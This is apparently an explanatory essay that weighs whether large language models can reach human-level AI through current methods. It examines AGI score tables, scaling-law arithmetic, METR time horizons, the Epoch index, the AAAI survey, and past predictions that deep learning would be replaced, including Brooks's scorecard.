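| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 | Ordinary engineering |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
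| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Standard breakthrough |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | Ordinary engineering |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Ordinary engineering |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5 was 43 points short, and ten of those points were for storing long-term memories. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary work to make up the rest, about three-quarters of the gap.

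Khoja gives even odds that the score will pass 95% by the end of 2028. That is close to a straight-line projection, since the score rose 30 points in the 29 months between the two models and at that pace would pass 95% in the autumn of 2028. But two models are a weak basis for a trend, and none of the rise came from long-term memory, the one ability that supposedly needs a breakthrough.

Hendrycks and colleagues haven't published scores for the models of 2026. In August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a November paper that builds on their framework, also uses the original scores. The 57% figure now describes a model more than a year old.

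### Does the weighting matter?

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, but changing them affects GPT-5's score only moderately. Counting long-term memory storage twice lowers the score from 57% to 52%, and counting the model's three best abilities twice raises it to 66%.

Averaging the scores at all is harder to justify. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst parts, and they warn that a model with 90% overall and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia. But in an average, good mathematics makes up for missing memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried a stricter calculation. For abilities scored s₁ to sₙ, he computes

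score(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest abilities count for more. A model that scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another gets 50% at p = 1, 30% as p approaches 0, and 18% at p = −1. Fourati then averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%.

A model's score on this measure depends heavily on memory. By Fourati's formula, a model that scored 100% on the other nine abilities and 0% on storing memories would get about 38% overall. Raising GPT-5's score for storing memories to 30%, with its other scores unchanged, would bring its overall score to about 55%. The same change would add only three points to its ordinary average.

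But the result depends heavily on how Fourati treats a zero. A single zero would make the whole score zero at p = 0 and below, so he replaces it with one millionth. If he had used one hundredth, GPT-5 would have scored about 36% instead of 24%, and no test of memory is precise enough to tell those two values apart from each other. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles (10% to 18%, depending on the version), but percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

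For Khoja's forecast the choice of formula matters less, because a model can't average above 95% with a large hole anywhere.

A bigger uncertainty is what counts as remembering. Aguilera Briones notes that the framework lets the grader choose the conditions for testing memory. One sample task is to recall a shopping list, and another is to say what the model discussed with someone yesterday. An assistant that saved notes from each conversation and searched them later could do both without changing its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide the weakness, and would prefer a model that adjusts its own weights. But a more lenient grader could award several of the ten points without any breakthrough.

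This also helps explain why Khoja and Patel have different dates for what sounds like the same advance. Khoja's date is for a model that passes memory tests, while Patel's is for an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his channel as well as a human employee would. The first could easily come years before the second.

### Is the rest ordinary engineering?

The best evidence for Khoja and Hiscott's view is that other developers had already outperformed GPT-5 in some of its weak areas. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions, while Anthropic's Claude models did so much less often. Sesame AI, a start-up, had better voice models than any of the large laboratories. If known methods have already solved much of a problem, catching up is ordinary engineering.

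Vision was also improving quickly. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are in a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, still below the human average. Some apparent reasoning failures turned out to be vision problems. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the testers described the patterns in words, which put them ahead of most people. An engineer also found that enlarging an ARC puzzle, without changing its logic, made models much worse at solving it.

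The scores are less encouraging. Those for storing memories, retrieving them and speed didn't rise between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and these three abilities account for 23 of the 43 missing points. The grading is coarse enough to hide small improvements. GPT-5 is also only one model, and Claude's record on made-up answers suggests that the lack of progress in retrieval was partly specific to OpenAI. But the table gives no reason to expect that models will gain those points on schedule.

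Intuitive physics is the most doubtful case, given how badly 2025 models did on IntPhys 2. Khoja and Hiscott write only that a significant improvement from ordinary work "would not surprise" them, which is much weaker than predicting human-level performance. LeCun thinks intuitive physics is where LLMs need replacing. If he is right, at least two breakthroughs are missing.

One later result favours the engineers. In the 2025 audit, GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out unstated rules from feedback. ARC-AGI-3 tests a harder version of this skill, and the leading models were still failing it earlier in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined the two models' reasoning logs to find out why they failed. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum when its software preserved its reasoning between requests. The benchmark's games are small,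 closed worlds with clear feedback, so this doesn't mean that models can adapt to a new job. But performance on this kind of task had improved enormously within about a year.

### What the AAAI survey asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a March 2025 report on the future of AI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing AI systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey is often cited as proof that most experts think LLMs can't lead to AGI.

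That headline changes the question in two ways. The survey question was about "scaling up current AI approaches", a category wider than language models. More importantly, it was about whether scaling would be enough, and the headline omits that condition. Fortune (2025) quotes the wording almost exactly but presents the result as support for LeCun. Hassabis could also have answered "unlikely", though he expects to keep today's methods and thinks AGI may arrive by 2030. So could Khoja, who gives even odds of AGI by 2028. The 76% therefore includes people who would replace LLMs altogether and people who think they need one more idea, and the survey results don't separate the two groups.

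The phrase "current AI approaches" was also hard to interpret at the time. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in late 2024, when the panel behind the report was already at work. Some respondents might have counted reinforcement learning on reasoning problems as a current approach and considered whether more of it would be enough, while others might have taken scaling to mean larger pre-training runs and seen reasoning models as the kind of new idea that scaling lacked. Respondents with either interpretation could have answered "unlikely" and still disagreed about whether the progress since then came from scaling current approaches.

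AAAI (2025) reports 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the result may not represent the society's members, let alone AI researchers in general. Academics may be less swayed by commercial hopes than employees of AI companies, but they see less of the companies' unreleased work.

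Some of the percentages cover only part of the sample. Just over 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning. Of those, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, as Marcus would expect. That is about 160 people, a third of the full sample, though The Decoder reports it as the view of over 60% of researchers. If a similar share skipped the question on AGI, the 76% represents about 200 people.

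The respondents also answered before LLMs achieved gold-medal results at the 2025 mathematical olympiad. Those who expected reasoning to need large amounts of symbolic machinery then had good reason to reconsider. Hassabis and Patel still make the report's other main criticisms, that models can't keep learning and have no lasting memory of events.

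## The view that current methods are enough

Leading figures at Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT, expect LLMs to reach human level through larger training runs, more reinforcement learning and steady small improvements. Most of them also expect new inventions along the way, but they don't think any has to be as big an advance as the transformer. Both companies sell LLMs, so their forecasts deserve the same caution as LeCun's.

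### What Amodei, Brockman and McGrew claim

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has held this view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thinks clever new techniques matter much less than the amount of computation, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working as training grows. He also listed conditions that keep the numbers inside the network stable. His list doesn't include any particular architecture, so a better one could replace the transformer without contradicting him. He and Altman, who bets that such an architecture exists, could therefore both be right.

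Amodei expects that reinforcement learning on a growing range of tasks will eventually give models skills that carry over to tasks outside the training set. His main example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and it did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for instance, it would continue the pattern, a crude form of statistical regression. Reinforcement learning is broadening in a similar way, from competition mathematics to code and now to many other tasks.

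He gives a 90% chance that within ten years this will produce "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners and can do any digital work. His hunch, at about even odds, is that it will take one to three years. He attributes about half of the remaining 10% to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

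He told Patel that existing training, plus what a model can pick up from a long input, "may just be enough", but he didn't know for sure. Anthropic is also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. That puts him close to Khoja and Hiscott, though they think AGI requires continual learning and he thinks AI could get most of the way without it.

In April 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models can go was over, and said "it is going to go to AGI". His "text models" are the GPT series, which also handles speech and images. He put current systems "70-80% there", which is a personal impression rather than a measurement, and expected the rest within a couple of years. The AGI he has in mind could do almost any intellectual task on a computer but would still fail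 at some things people find easy.

By September his claim had become looser. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that whether a system that learns is "a transformer or something else" is a detail, as is whether its memory sits in its weights or in a file of notes. He said progress looks exponential from a distance and like a series of paradigm shifts up close. This view is reasonable but much harder to disprove than the one he gave in April, because any new method that works would count as part of the exponential.

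Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, comes closest to saying that the big ideas have all been found already. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* lists the three he has in mind: transformers, pre-training at scale, and reasoning. He thinks these will shape the next decade or more. But he expected pre-training to bring diminishing returns in 2025 and reasoning to become the main source of gains.

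### The scaling laws

Confidence that more computation will keep helping comes largely from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published the best-known one. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that this formula described the results:

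L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next.
- A and B set the size of the errors that come from having too few parameters and too little data.
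- The exponents a and b set how fast those errors shrink as N and D grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

Giving a model ten times the parameters divides the parameter term by 10^0.34, or about 2.19, which leaves 46% of it. The total loss falls much less. Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result, had 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and the same data, the middle term drops to 0.038 and the total to 1.89, an improvement of about 2%.

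The next tenfold increase in N would again remove just over half of the parameter term, but the term would already be smaller, so the reduction would be too. Training computation grows roughly with N times D, so increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times as much computation. The formula therefore gives some support to both sides, since the gains are predictable over a very wide range but each requires far more computation than the last.

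Later work revised the constants but kept the form of the equation. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. They estimated about 0.35 for a and 0.37 for b. With these values, the parameter example hardly changes, but ten times the data cuts the data term by 57% instead of 48%. Hoffmann and colleagues had themselves corrected an earlier scaling law from OpenAI, which had led developers to build models too large for their training data.

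*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found similar curves in recurrent language models, which are not transformers. This supports Amodei's view that the architecture is not what makes scaling work, although it may affect how much a developer gets for the money.

The 2022 formula covers only pre-training. Patel pointed out to Amodei that nobody had published a comparable law for reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. He said Anthropic sees the same pattern on many other tasks. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, however, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that scores in their experiments followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off at a height that depended on the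 training recipe. Developers can get past a plateau by finding a better recipe, but that progress comes from research as well as scale.

### What a lower loss means for abilities

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" with more computing power. But the published formulas predict a model's loss, not its abilities, and the two are only loosely connected.

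Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 14% on average (the geometric mean). At a loss of 1.89 that probability is 15%, and at the floor of 1.69 it would be 18%. These numbers alone don't show whether the improvement came from knowing more football results or from being better at algebra. They also don't show at what loss a model could run a company, or whether any loss would be low enough.

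A small change in loss can nonetheless produce a large change in what a model can do. By the same arithmetic as LeCun's compounding-error argument, improving the success rate per step from 90% to 98% on a 20-step task raises the share of finished attempts from 12% to 67%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because the tests give credit only for a perfect answer, even though the underlying skill improves smoothly. So a model may already be progressing towards an ability it completely lacks today, but the loss curve looks the same whether or not it is.

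Reinforcement learning connects more directly to abilities because it rewards finished tasks, but its weakness is that it needs something to reward. Brockman told Kantrowitz that developers have become very good at training models on tasks they can measure, and that judging a poem is much harder than checking a program. His answer is to have AI grade the work against written criteria. Patel noted that people learn both kinds of work, and suspected that the emphasis on checkable tasks reflects doubt about generalisation. Amodei answered that skills already carry over from checkable tasks to others. He cited no figures for how far they carry over, which is probably the most important open question for his forecast.

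### The argument from small steps

The other main argument is that most of the past decade's progress came from incremental work, so whatever is still missing may come that way too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes AI as "rarely advanced by 'eureka!' moments". It lists the transformer among the exceptions, along with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Ideas of that size arrive years apart, and between them researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

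A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible shows how much small improvements can add up. By early 2025, contestants had cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 separate changes, which touched nearly every part of the model and its training. On average, each change made training only about 14% faster. The transformer also came partly from a series of smaller steps. Researchers were already using attention with recurrent networks in translation systems in 2014, and the 2017 transformer paper combined it with several other ideas.

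Anthropic also lists abilities that models once seemed fundamentally to lack but later became good at, such as explaining why a joke is funny or working out what another person believes. The company thinks research judgement may be next. It selected 129 moments from January to March 2026 when one of its researchers had taken a wrong path, and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. A model from November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and one from April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because the sample included only bad human choices and another copy of Claude did the judging, the test can't show that models have better judgement than researchers, but it's fair evidence that they are improving.

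The usual reply is that cars did not come from improving horses. The best technology for a job often comes from a different line of work, one that performs badly until it suddenly becomes important. This is a good argument that something will eventually replace LLMs, but a weaker argument that LLMs will stall, because early cars were only a little better than horses and the speed of travel rose fairly smoothly through the change.

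A more serious problem is that the list of abilities includes only gaps that ordinary work has closed, so it can't show how often such work fails. Storing long-term memories, for example, didn't improve at all between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anthropic itself calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods and architectures can produce the judgement needed to choose research problems. The history shows that a missing ability can arrive without a paradigm shift, but not that all of them will.

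### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the trend that people on this side of the debate cite most. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. The time horizon measures difficulty by how long the work takes people, and the model may finish much faster.

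METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a horizon of three and a half minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Anthropic gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The horizon has doubled about every six and a half months since 2019. Since 2024 it has doubled every three to four months, depending on who calculates it and from which data.

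Estimates of the horizon vary. Anthropic puts Claude Sonnet 3.7's at about an hour and a half, while METR's revised set of tasks puts it at 60 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. These differences are small compared with the horizon's growth, which has been more than a hundredfold.

METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, because few of them are that long. When a model passes most of the tasks it attempts, the estimate of the task length at which its success rate falls to half depends on a handful of tasks and the assumed shape of the curve. Mythos Preview's figure is therefore a lower bound, and METR's chart can't show whether the trend has continued, slowed or sped up since the spring of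 2026.

The 50% standard is also lower than most employers would accept. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that horizons at 80% reliability were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. If the fitted curve still holds at 99% reliability, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would reach that level only on tasks that take a person under four minutes.

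Requiring higher reliability mostly pushes the date back, though. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the 80% horizon has been doubling every 4.2 months, about as fast as the 50% horizon. At that rate, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about ten months, and the 99% horizon trails it by about two and a half years. These delays are short compared with the decades that separate the forecasts in this debate. The weak point is the assumption that rare failures will decline as fast as common ones. They could have different causes, and METR's tasks can't measure them well.

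### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI has a broader measure, the Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. A model earns more for passing a hard test than an easy one, and Epoch can compare models that never took the same tests. When a benchmark becomes too easy for new models, harder ones extend the scale.

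GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The score rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra, so the faster pace has continued.

The index doesn't clearly show another acceleration. Astra's score is close to an extrapolation of the trend since 2024. However, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and argued for slowing it down. He may have been thinking of abilities that the index doesn't cover, or of unreleased models.

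The index's units have no fixed meaning, and no score marks human level, so it can show that progress is steady but not how far models are from human level. It also misses abilities that the benchmarks don't test. For example, an hour-long test can't measure whether a model remembers anything the next day.

The faster growth began in 2024, within months of the first reasoning models, which Khoja and Hiscott use as an example of a standard breakthrough. If those models caused much of the speed-up, the trend is evidence for current methods plus an occasional new idea of that size, and extending it to human level assumes that such ideas will keep coming. Amodei and Brockman would probably accept this description, which would leave little disagreement between them and people who say that one or two breakthroughs are missing.

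### From test tasks to jobs

Benchmarks test tasks that come with clear instructions and a way to score the result. Work in real jobs is often less clearly defined and harder to score, so a forecast about tasks can come true with little effect on jobs. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within three years it would be hard to tell an AI from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had come true, but he had assumed that such a system would also automate large parts of white-collar work, which had not happened.

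The gap is clearest in software because models are very good at writing code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In February, Amodei estimated the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20%. Writing code is only part of producing software, and as that part gets faster, the others take up most of the time.

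Amodei attributes much of the delay to slow adoption. Large companies need legal approval, security checks and training before they can use a new tool, even one that works. Patel isn't convinced, because companies go through far more trouble to hire people, and an AI could read all of a firm's files in minutes. He has a point, since a model that could do a whole job should be easier to take on than a new employee.

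The better reply is that models are also improving on messy work. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff give Claude, its success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the mix of tasks may have changed. But these were real work problems, often with no clear specification, and those two caveats are unlikely to account for all of a nearly threefold increase.

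### How long the trends can last

Marcus objects that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature. In an October 2025 talk quoted by R&D World, he compared them to Moore's Law, the repeated doubling over decades of the number of transistors on a chip, which he said "ran out". He took two disappointing releases, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, as signs that the trend was already fading. It has not faded on Epoch's index, where the best score has risen by 17 points since GPT-5. His general point still stands, because a formula fitted to past models may not hold for much larger ones.

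Computation is the most obvious limit. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 specialised chips. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data would take a hundred times the computation, or ten million of the same chips running for the same length of time. Better chips and more efficient methods reduce that number. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* offers a guess that improvements other than computation drove about half of AI progress over the preceding five years. If so, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow progress without stopping it, although researchers also need chips to test new methods.

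Anthropic acknowledges that AI progress that looks exponential may turn out to be the lower half of an S-curve, and that further progress might then require a new architecture to replace the transformer. The company considers this unlikely because no ability it can measure has started to level off. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since an S-curve looks like an exponential until shortly before it bends.

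But the trend would only need to last a few more years to go from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours. That is seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at the recent pace and about four at the older pace of one every seven months. Moore's Law held for far longer, and chip makers kept it going by changing their techniques several times.

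## How earlier predictions of replacement turned out

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has been the dominant approach in AI since 2012, and LLMs are built with it. By about 2017, people had begun to predict its end. Enough time has passed to check several of those predictions, which are the same kind that LeCun is now making about LLMs. Forecasts that human-level AI would arrive by a date now past can also be checked, and they are relevant to the views of Amodei and Brockman.

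### Predictions that neural networks had run their course

In March 1995 Vladimir Vapnik bet Larry Jackel, a colleague at Bell Labs, a fancy dinner that in ten years "no one in his right mind" would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Vapnik had helped invent a rival method called the support vector machine. LeCun signed as a witness, and thirty years later he used almost the same words about LLMs. By 2005 most machine-learning researchers had turned to methods like Vapnik's. But Vapnik had bet that no one would use the older networks, and he lost because banks were still reading cheques with a type that LeCun had developed before the bet.

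Geoffrey Hinton's prediction is better known because he was criticising his own work. He had helped establish back-propagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error by passing the error backwards through the layers. In September 2017 he told the news site Axios that he was deeply suspicious of it, and Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) quotes his advice to "throw it all away and start again." According to Worcester Polytechnic Institute, he doubted that back-propagation worked enough like the brain or could keep the technology advancing. The method was by then about thirty years old, and MIT Technology Review (2017) pointed out that nearly every AI advance in the news depended on it.

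Hinton gave no date, and he was recommending a research direction as much as making a forecast. Nine years later, the leading models still learn by back-propagation. Hinton himself proposed a replacement, the forward-forward algorithm, in 2022, but developers of large models haven't adopted it. By 2023 he had come to suspect that back-propagation might be a better learning method than the brain's.

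In January 2018, Marcus asked in a section heading of *Deep Learning* whether the field was approaching a wall. As epigraphs he used Hinton's remarks and one from Chollet, who had written a few weeks earlier that deep learning had reached "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech. In March 2022, Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling might already be near its limits. OpenAI released ChatGPT within nine months and GPT-4 after a year, and the best score on Epoch's index has since risen by about 41 points. Marcus can reply that he meant genuine comprehension and reliability, which benchmarks measure badly, and GPT-5 did still make up many answers in 2025. But progress continued, whereas "hitting a wall" suggests that it was about to stop.

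Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, based a similar prediction partly on data. She tracked the words in the abstracts of AI papers in a large public archive. The counts showed a shift from hand-written rules to machine learning around 2000, then the rise of neural networks after 2010, then growing interest in reinforcement learning. She combined this with a longer pattern in which a different technique led each decade:

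- neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s
- symbolic methods in the 1970s
- systems of hand-written expert knowledge in the 1980s
- Bayesian networks, which reason with probabilities, in the 1990s
- support vector machines in the 2000s
- neural networks again in the 2010s

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that the 2020s should be no different from earlier decades, which meant that the era of deep learning might soon end. The article's subheading was more definite on the day of publication, stating that the era "is coming to an end". A later copy of the page has "may come to an end".

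The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. The archive's AI papers only go back to 1993, so the counts can't support claims about earlier decades, and Hao describes the 1990s and 2000s as a steady competition between methods, with no clear winner. By 2026 deep learning had led the field for 14 years, longer than any other technique in the list, though the prediction hasn't strictly failed because the 2020s aren't over. The trend she measured, toward reinforcement learning, was a better guide than the cycle. Reinforcement learning did become central to the leading systems, but developers used it to train deep networks, not to replace them.

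### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has kept an unusually careful record of his own predictions. He is a roboticist who directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018, he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and said readers could hold him to them. He predicted that each development would happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime. He has reviewed the list every January since, adding comments without changing the original wording. He warned at the start that defining a prediction precisely is "almost impossible".

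Two of his predictions were about the end of deep learning:

- By 2020, the popular press would start to run stories saying that the era of deep learning was over.
- A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. Someone was already working on it, he added, and had already published papers about it.

In January 2020 Brooks thought that the press stories he had predicted had not quite arrived, because only outside contributors were writing them. A year later he counted the prediction as fulfilled, mainly because of an article in The Economist about AI's limitations. That is weak evidence, since an article can discuss AI's limitations without declaring the end of an era. Hao's article would have been better evidence, because she was a reporter and had written almost exactly what he predicted, although her magazine is closer to the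 technical press than the popular one. The prediction was also only about journalism, and it came true while deep learning itself was thriving.

The second prediction matters more here. In the same January 2021 review, Brooks saw no real candidates for the next big thing. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a large transformer, half a year earlier, and he called it a mirage that would never be part of a serious product. In January 2022 he listed transformers as a candidate, along with foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and unsupervised learning, but complained that all three came from deep learning. He wrote that if nothing else turned up, he would "probably have to give" himself a bad grade.

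A year later, just after ChatGPT's release, Brooks suggested that the next big thing might be neurosymbolic AI. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* quotes him saying that LLMs "may find a niche" but that their novelty would wear off.

In January 2024 Brooks declared his prediction correct. He wrote that LLMs had clearly become the next big thing by March 2023, and that the main idea behind them was in a 2017 paper, *Attention Is All You Need*. He admitted to some luck on both points. The blog New Savanna (2024) reprinted the passage, and the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) also reported that the prediction had come true in 2023. The Times article didn't address whether an LLM is something beyond deep learning.

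LLMs are not a successor to deep learning. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, himself describes them as built on top of deep networks, with many more layers. By the wording of his 2018 prediction, the next big thing has not yet emerged, and by the standard he set in 2022, he should give himself a bad grade. His best defence is that in 2022 he also described the next big thing as whatever would replace deep learning as the "go to hot topic" in AI. LLMs did replace it in that sense, and within the time he predicted. But this turns a prediction about technology into one about what people in the field are excited about. A fair score would be that he was right about the timing of the excitement and right that the key paper already existed, but has so far been wrong about a successor to deep learning, which has until the end of 2027 to appear.

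Brooks has judged another of his predictions more strictly. He expected products by 2025 that could hold a conversation with long-term context, and he now calls that too optimistic. He has also been too pessimistic. In January 2024 he wrote that another AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", as IFLScience's *The AI Winter Is Coming In 2024, A Top Scientist Predicts* reported, but none has followed.

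### His prediction for 2036

In March 2025, Brooks predicted in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that academics will develop "neuralish systems" well beyond the simple units in today's networks. Brooks expects several candidates but predicts that "clear winners will not yet emerge by 2036". Researchers had settled on the design of today's units by 1960, and Brooks considers it extremely primitive compared with what neuroscience has since learned about real neurons.

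He does see strong reasons to replace it. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and its weights take up more than a terabyte, too much for a phone or a cheap robot. But he thinks getting from a laboratory demonstration to a system that works at scale takes much longer than most people assume. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* puts the usual time from a new research idea to a solid demonstration at ten to twenty years. Neural networks took about sixty, and people declared them dead many times. When a reader asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people in all his earlier examples had also thought their time was different. His reply doesn't address the argument that AI will speed up research itself, which would be a new reason for cycles to shorten.

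Brooks expects no new form of neural computation to be a clear winner by 2036, and LeCun expects LLMs to be obsolete by 2030. Both could be right, because a JEPA has the same kind of units as an LLM and would not count as a new form of neural computation. Neither would a new architecture that replaced the transformer but kept the old units. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, plans to review the new predictions every January until 2037, but he hasn't defined what would make a winner clear.

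### The predictions compared

The table lists the predictions in order of date.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by late 2026 | How clear is the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vapnik, 1995 | No sane person will still use neural networks like those of 1995 | March 2005 | Banks still used them | Clear: wrong |
| Hinton, 2017 | Abandon back-propagation and start again | None | Leading models still use it | Unclear: advice more than forecast |
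| Marcus, 2018 | Deep learning may be approaching a wall | None | Large gains followed | Unclear: posed as a question |
| Brooks, 2018 | The press will run stories that deep learning is over | 2020 | A few such stories appeared | Fairly clear: right, but easy to satisfy |
| Brooks, 2018 | An agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | LLMs, which are deep learning | Disputed: right on timing, otherwise unfulfilled |
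| Hao and Domingos, 2019 | The era of deep learning may soon end | Roughly the end of the 2020s | Deep learning is more dominant | Still open, but looks wrong |
| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Faster progress on benchmarks | Fairly clear: wrong, unless "wall" means only reliability |
| Brooks, 2025 | No clear winner among new kinds of neural computation | 2036 | None yet | Still open |

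None of the predictions that have come due was right about the technology itself. But only Vapnik's both predicted decline and was specific enough to be proven clearly wrong. Most of the others can't be clearly proven wrong, so the table is weaker evidence against today's predictions of replacement than a list of clear failures would be.

### Two replacements that did happen

Image recognition changed in 2012 at the annual ImageNet competition, in which programs labelled photographs from 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each picture, and it failed if none was correct. Most teams designed detectors for edges and textures by hand and trained only the last stage, which sorted the results into categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton instead entered a convolutional network, which learns a set of small filters and slides each one across the whole picture, so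 it can recognise a cat's ear wherever it appears. Their network failed on 15.3% of the pictures, while its best rival failed on 26.2%. The winner in 2011 had failed on about 26%, so the older methods had stopped improving.

The rest of the field switched within about a year. The great majority of entrants in 2013 used convolutional networks, and the winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. According to Brooks, Kunihiko Fukushima had first described a convolutional network in English in 1979, and LeCun was training them with back-propagation by the end of the 1980s.

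Hinton and LeCun had argued for decades that neural networks would prevail over other approaches, but hardly anyone outside their circle expected it to happen so soon. Domingos told Hao that in 2011 it would have sounded crazy to predict that deep learning would be on front pages within a few years.

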